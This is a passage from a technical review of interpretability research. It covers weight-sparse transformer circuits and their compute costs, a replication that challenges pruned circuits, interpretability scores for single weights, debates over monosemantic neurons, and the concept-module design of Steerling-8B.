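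Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another, described earlier, indicates the type of mark by its sign. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher might be able to find this mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

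The circuit that counts nested lists is harder to understand. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and the simplified description leaves out 59 minor components with another 1,217 connections. But the description correctly predicted a second failure, besides the one on long nested lists. The circuit averages its bracket signal over the preceding text, so an unmatched bracket in a comment should make a flat list look nested. With such a bracket in a comment, the model did close a flat list with two brackets instead of one.

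### Scaling and its limits

Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Gao and colleagues reduced both circuit size and loss by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. A wider model has more possible positions for those weights and fewer of them per neuron. More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

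A developer can accept a larger model in exchange for interpretability, as in the Sparse Transformer, but weight-sparse models require a much greater increase in compute. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are built to multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. Multiplied this way, a matrix in which only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero takes about as long as a full one. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on the general-purpose cores that can skip individual zeros. Skipping zeros saves time only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero.

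Training also needs computation and memory that sparse multiplication doesn't save. The software computes a gradient for every weight, including those at zero, because any of those might become nonzero again. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight. Gao and colleagues expect improvements, for example from fewer dead neurons, but they do not expect sparse models to catch up with dense ones even on specialised chips, because the wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They conclude that nobody will train a frontier model this way.

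Their alternative is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the sparse model alongside the dense model and connect the two with "bridges", which translate activations in both directions before each attention and MLP layer. The bridges are trained to translate accurately. Hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other are also trained to make the same predictions as the dense model.

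In one test, the researchers gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse coordinate that records the type of mark towards its value for a single mark, then passed the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked cases show that a bridge can find a direction that influences the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one. If bridges work more widely, the penalty for sparsity would fall once on the researchers studying a model, and not on its users. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the penalty by covering only a narrow but important subject, such as deception.

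### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

A 2026 replication, using models trained on simple English stories, casts doubt on the circuits themselves. It reproduced the basic result on two of three tasks. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

The replication then used a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Training on ordinary stories wouldn't teach a model to do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real task of matching "he" or "she" to a name took about 10 nodes. So removing the right parts of a model can create a behaviour that the full model never shows.

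Pruned circuits also behaved differently from the full model on new inputs. In one task, a sentence names two people and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. The pruning data contained only pairs of names with different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used this shortcut, which fails almost completely when the genders match. The full model can't have been relying on it, because it was right 81% of the time when the genders matched, compared with 89% when they differed.

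Part of the problem comes from LayerNorm. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 to the right answer's direction, and the final LayerNorm divides their total of 2 by 4, giving 0.5. If pruning keeps only five of those nodes, their total is 0.5, but removing the rest of the network may also shrink the divisor to 1. The result is still 0.5, so the circuit seems to reproduce the whole computation with a quarter of the nodes. If the divisor stayed at 4, the result would be only 0.125.

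Freezing the divisors in this way made the circuits much larger at the same task loss. The circuits generalised better to names of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. Rescaling is therefore only one source of misleadingly small circuits.

These results do not directly overturn the 16-fold figure. The replication set the discarded nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations, which may be more faithful. But their method has a similar loophole, because it rescales the output scores after pruning. The criticism also concerns pruning, not sparse weights, which may still make the model easier to understand.

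The same doubt applies to the Sparse Transformer's circuits of about a dozen neurons. Korznikov and colleagues also set the excluded neurons to zero, searched for the combination that worked best, and used a model with RMSNorm, which rescales activations. Repeating their search with RMSNorm's divisors frozen would be an easy check. A stricter check would remove many random subsets of the excluded neurons. A circuit that works only when one particular set is removed would fail this test.

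### The meaning of individual weights

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids the problems of pruning by studying weights one at a time across ordinary text. It sets a weight to zero and finds the tokens whose predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short tests that might describe those tokens, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

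To score a test, the researchers first measure how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. They then switch the weight on only where the test is true, and separately only where it is false, and measure what fraction of that rise each removes. The score is the smaller of the first fraction and one minus the second. For example, if the fractions are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if it scores at least 0.75 with a test that is true for no more than half of all tokens.

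The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the test | New text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight-sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense, varied text) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

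The two story models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparse training made a nonzero weight about six times as likely to have a reliable description. However, the comparison doesn't control for loss, and the dense model probably predicts text better. Single weights in dense models also tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to separate from noise, so the measurement somewhat favours sparse models.

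Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. The true share of interpretable weights may be higher, since the tests mostly check one token and its neighbours and cannot express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Using a stronger language model to write the tests also raised the pass rates, by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models ranked in the same order.

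### Do single-meaning units help or harm a network?

The losses in capability described so far come from side effects of each method, such as wasted computation and dead neurons. Competition could also reduce capability for a more basic reason, if networks work better when their units have several meanings. Some researchers have tested this by rewarding or penalising selective units directly.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did so in image classifiers. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

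SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1. They then trained networks to minimise

loss = cross-entropy − α · (average SI)

so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

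In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity cut its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at the highest. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but selectivity could be cut by more than half with no effect on accuracy.

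A network could avoid the penalty by rotating its class information away from the unit axes, as in the earlier example of two features at 45°. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the network had not simply moved the same selectivity to other directions.

This is good evidence that forcing hidden units to specialise in classes harms an image classifier, but weaker evidence about monosemantic units, because a unit can have a single meaning without being selective for a class. A detector for stripes should respond to zebras, tigers and some shirts, and a reward for class selectivity would push it towards responding to only one of them. Competition does not specify which feature a unit should represent, so it need not do the same harm.

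For language models, researchers disagree about whether to encourage or discourage monosemantic neurons. Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that reducing monosemanticity improves performance. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) replies that this conclusion rests on comparisons between models of different sizes, which show no consistent pattern. By the measure used in those comparisons, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one.

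The measure itself is doubtful. It multiplies a neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector, and Gurnee and colleagues derived it from a simple case in which n mutually exclusive features share a plane. The product should then be

cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

This is ⅓ for three features, 0 for four and −1 for six, so a lower value should mean that more features share the space. But in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, where the true features were known, the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, so the formula would have classed them as highly polysemantic.

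Yan and colleagues prefer to compare a model with itself before and after training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour answers people prefer. After DPO, a Llama 2 model's activations on different inputs were less similar, which they take as a sign of monosemanticity. Adding a penalty on correlated activations strengthened this effect and improved performance on the preference task. They conclude that developers should encourage monosemanticity.

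That conclusion does not follow from the similarity measure, which depends only on the angle between two activation vectors. A rotation can make every neuron respond to both inputs without changing that angle. The experiment suggests that more varied activations help preference training, but it provides little evidence about whether neurons have single meanings. Neither side has measured monosemanticity well enough to settle the dispute. Jermyn and colleagues measured monosemanticity directly, but only in toy networks.

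### The largest models designed to be interpretable

Anthropic's SoLU model from 2022, with about 50 billion parameters, is still the largest in the first table, and the largest k-winner model has around 1 billion. The best-documented recent model with more than 1 billion parameters relies on labelled concepts instead of competition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and comes from Guide Labs.

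Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. An automatic system labelled its training text with over 33,000 concepts. A concept module sits between the transformer and the final layer that scores each possible token, and every concept adds a separate amount to those scores. We can therefore measure exactly how much a concept contributed to a token, or turn the concept up or down. The module can also represent information that the labels don't cover. But the contributions don't show how the transformer determined that a concept applied. Readable neurons would help explain that part of the computation.

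Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The gap could come from the concept module, the smaller amount of compute or the use of diffusion. The comparison can't separate these causes, so it doesn't measure how much the concept module reduces capability.

They also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of compute, which is a much better test. They found that the module shifts the compute-optimal scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount, and concluded that interpretability doesn't reduce capability more at larger scales. But such exponents normally describe how quickly the best model size and amount of data grow with compute, so a fixed shift in them doesn't guarantee a fixed gap in loss. The loss gap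 at each compute budget is more important evidence.

Extrapolating to 8 billion parameters is also uncertain. The smaller models predicted Steerling's loss to within 0.11 nats. That is fairly accurate for the total loss, but it is almost as large as the entire increase in loss from self-ablation in its best case, so an error of that size could hide a substantial increase from the concept module. Training an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module would measure that increase directly.

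The proportion of extra parameters seems to shrink as models grow. The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in frontier models. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a four-layer model with the Steerling design and 623 concepts has 6.07 million parameters, 44% more than the ordinary version's 4.21 million. Another concept-based design in the same comparison more than doubles the count, to 9.78 million. At that size, a comparison that ignores total parameters could hide much of the loss in capability, while at 8 billion parameters the extra ones hardly matter.
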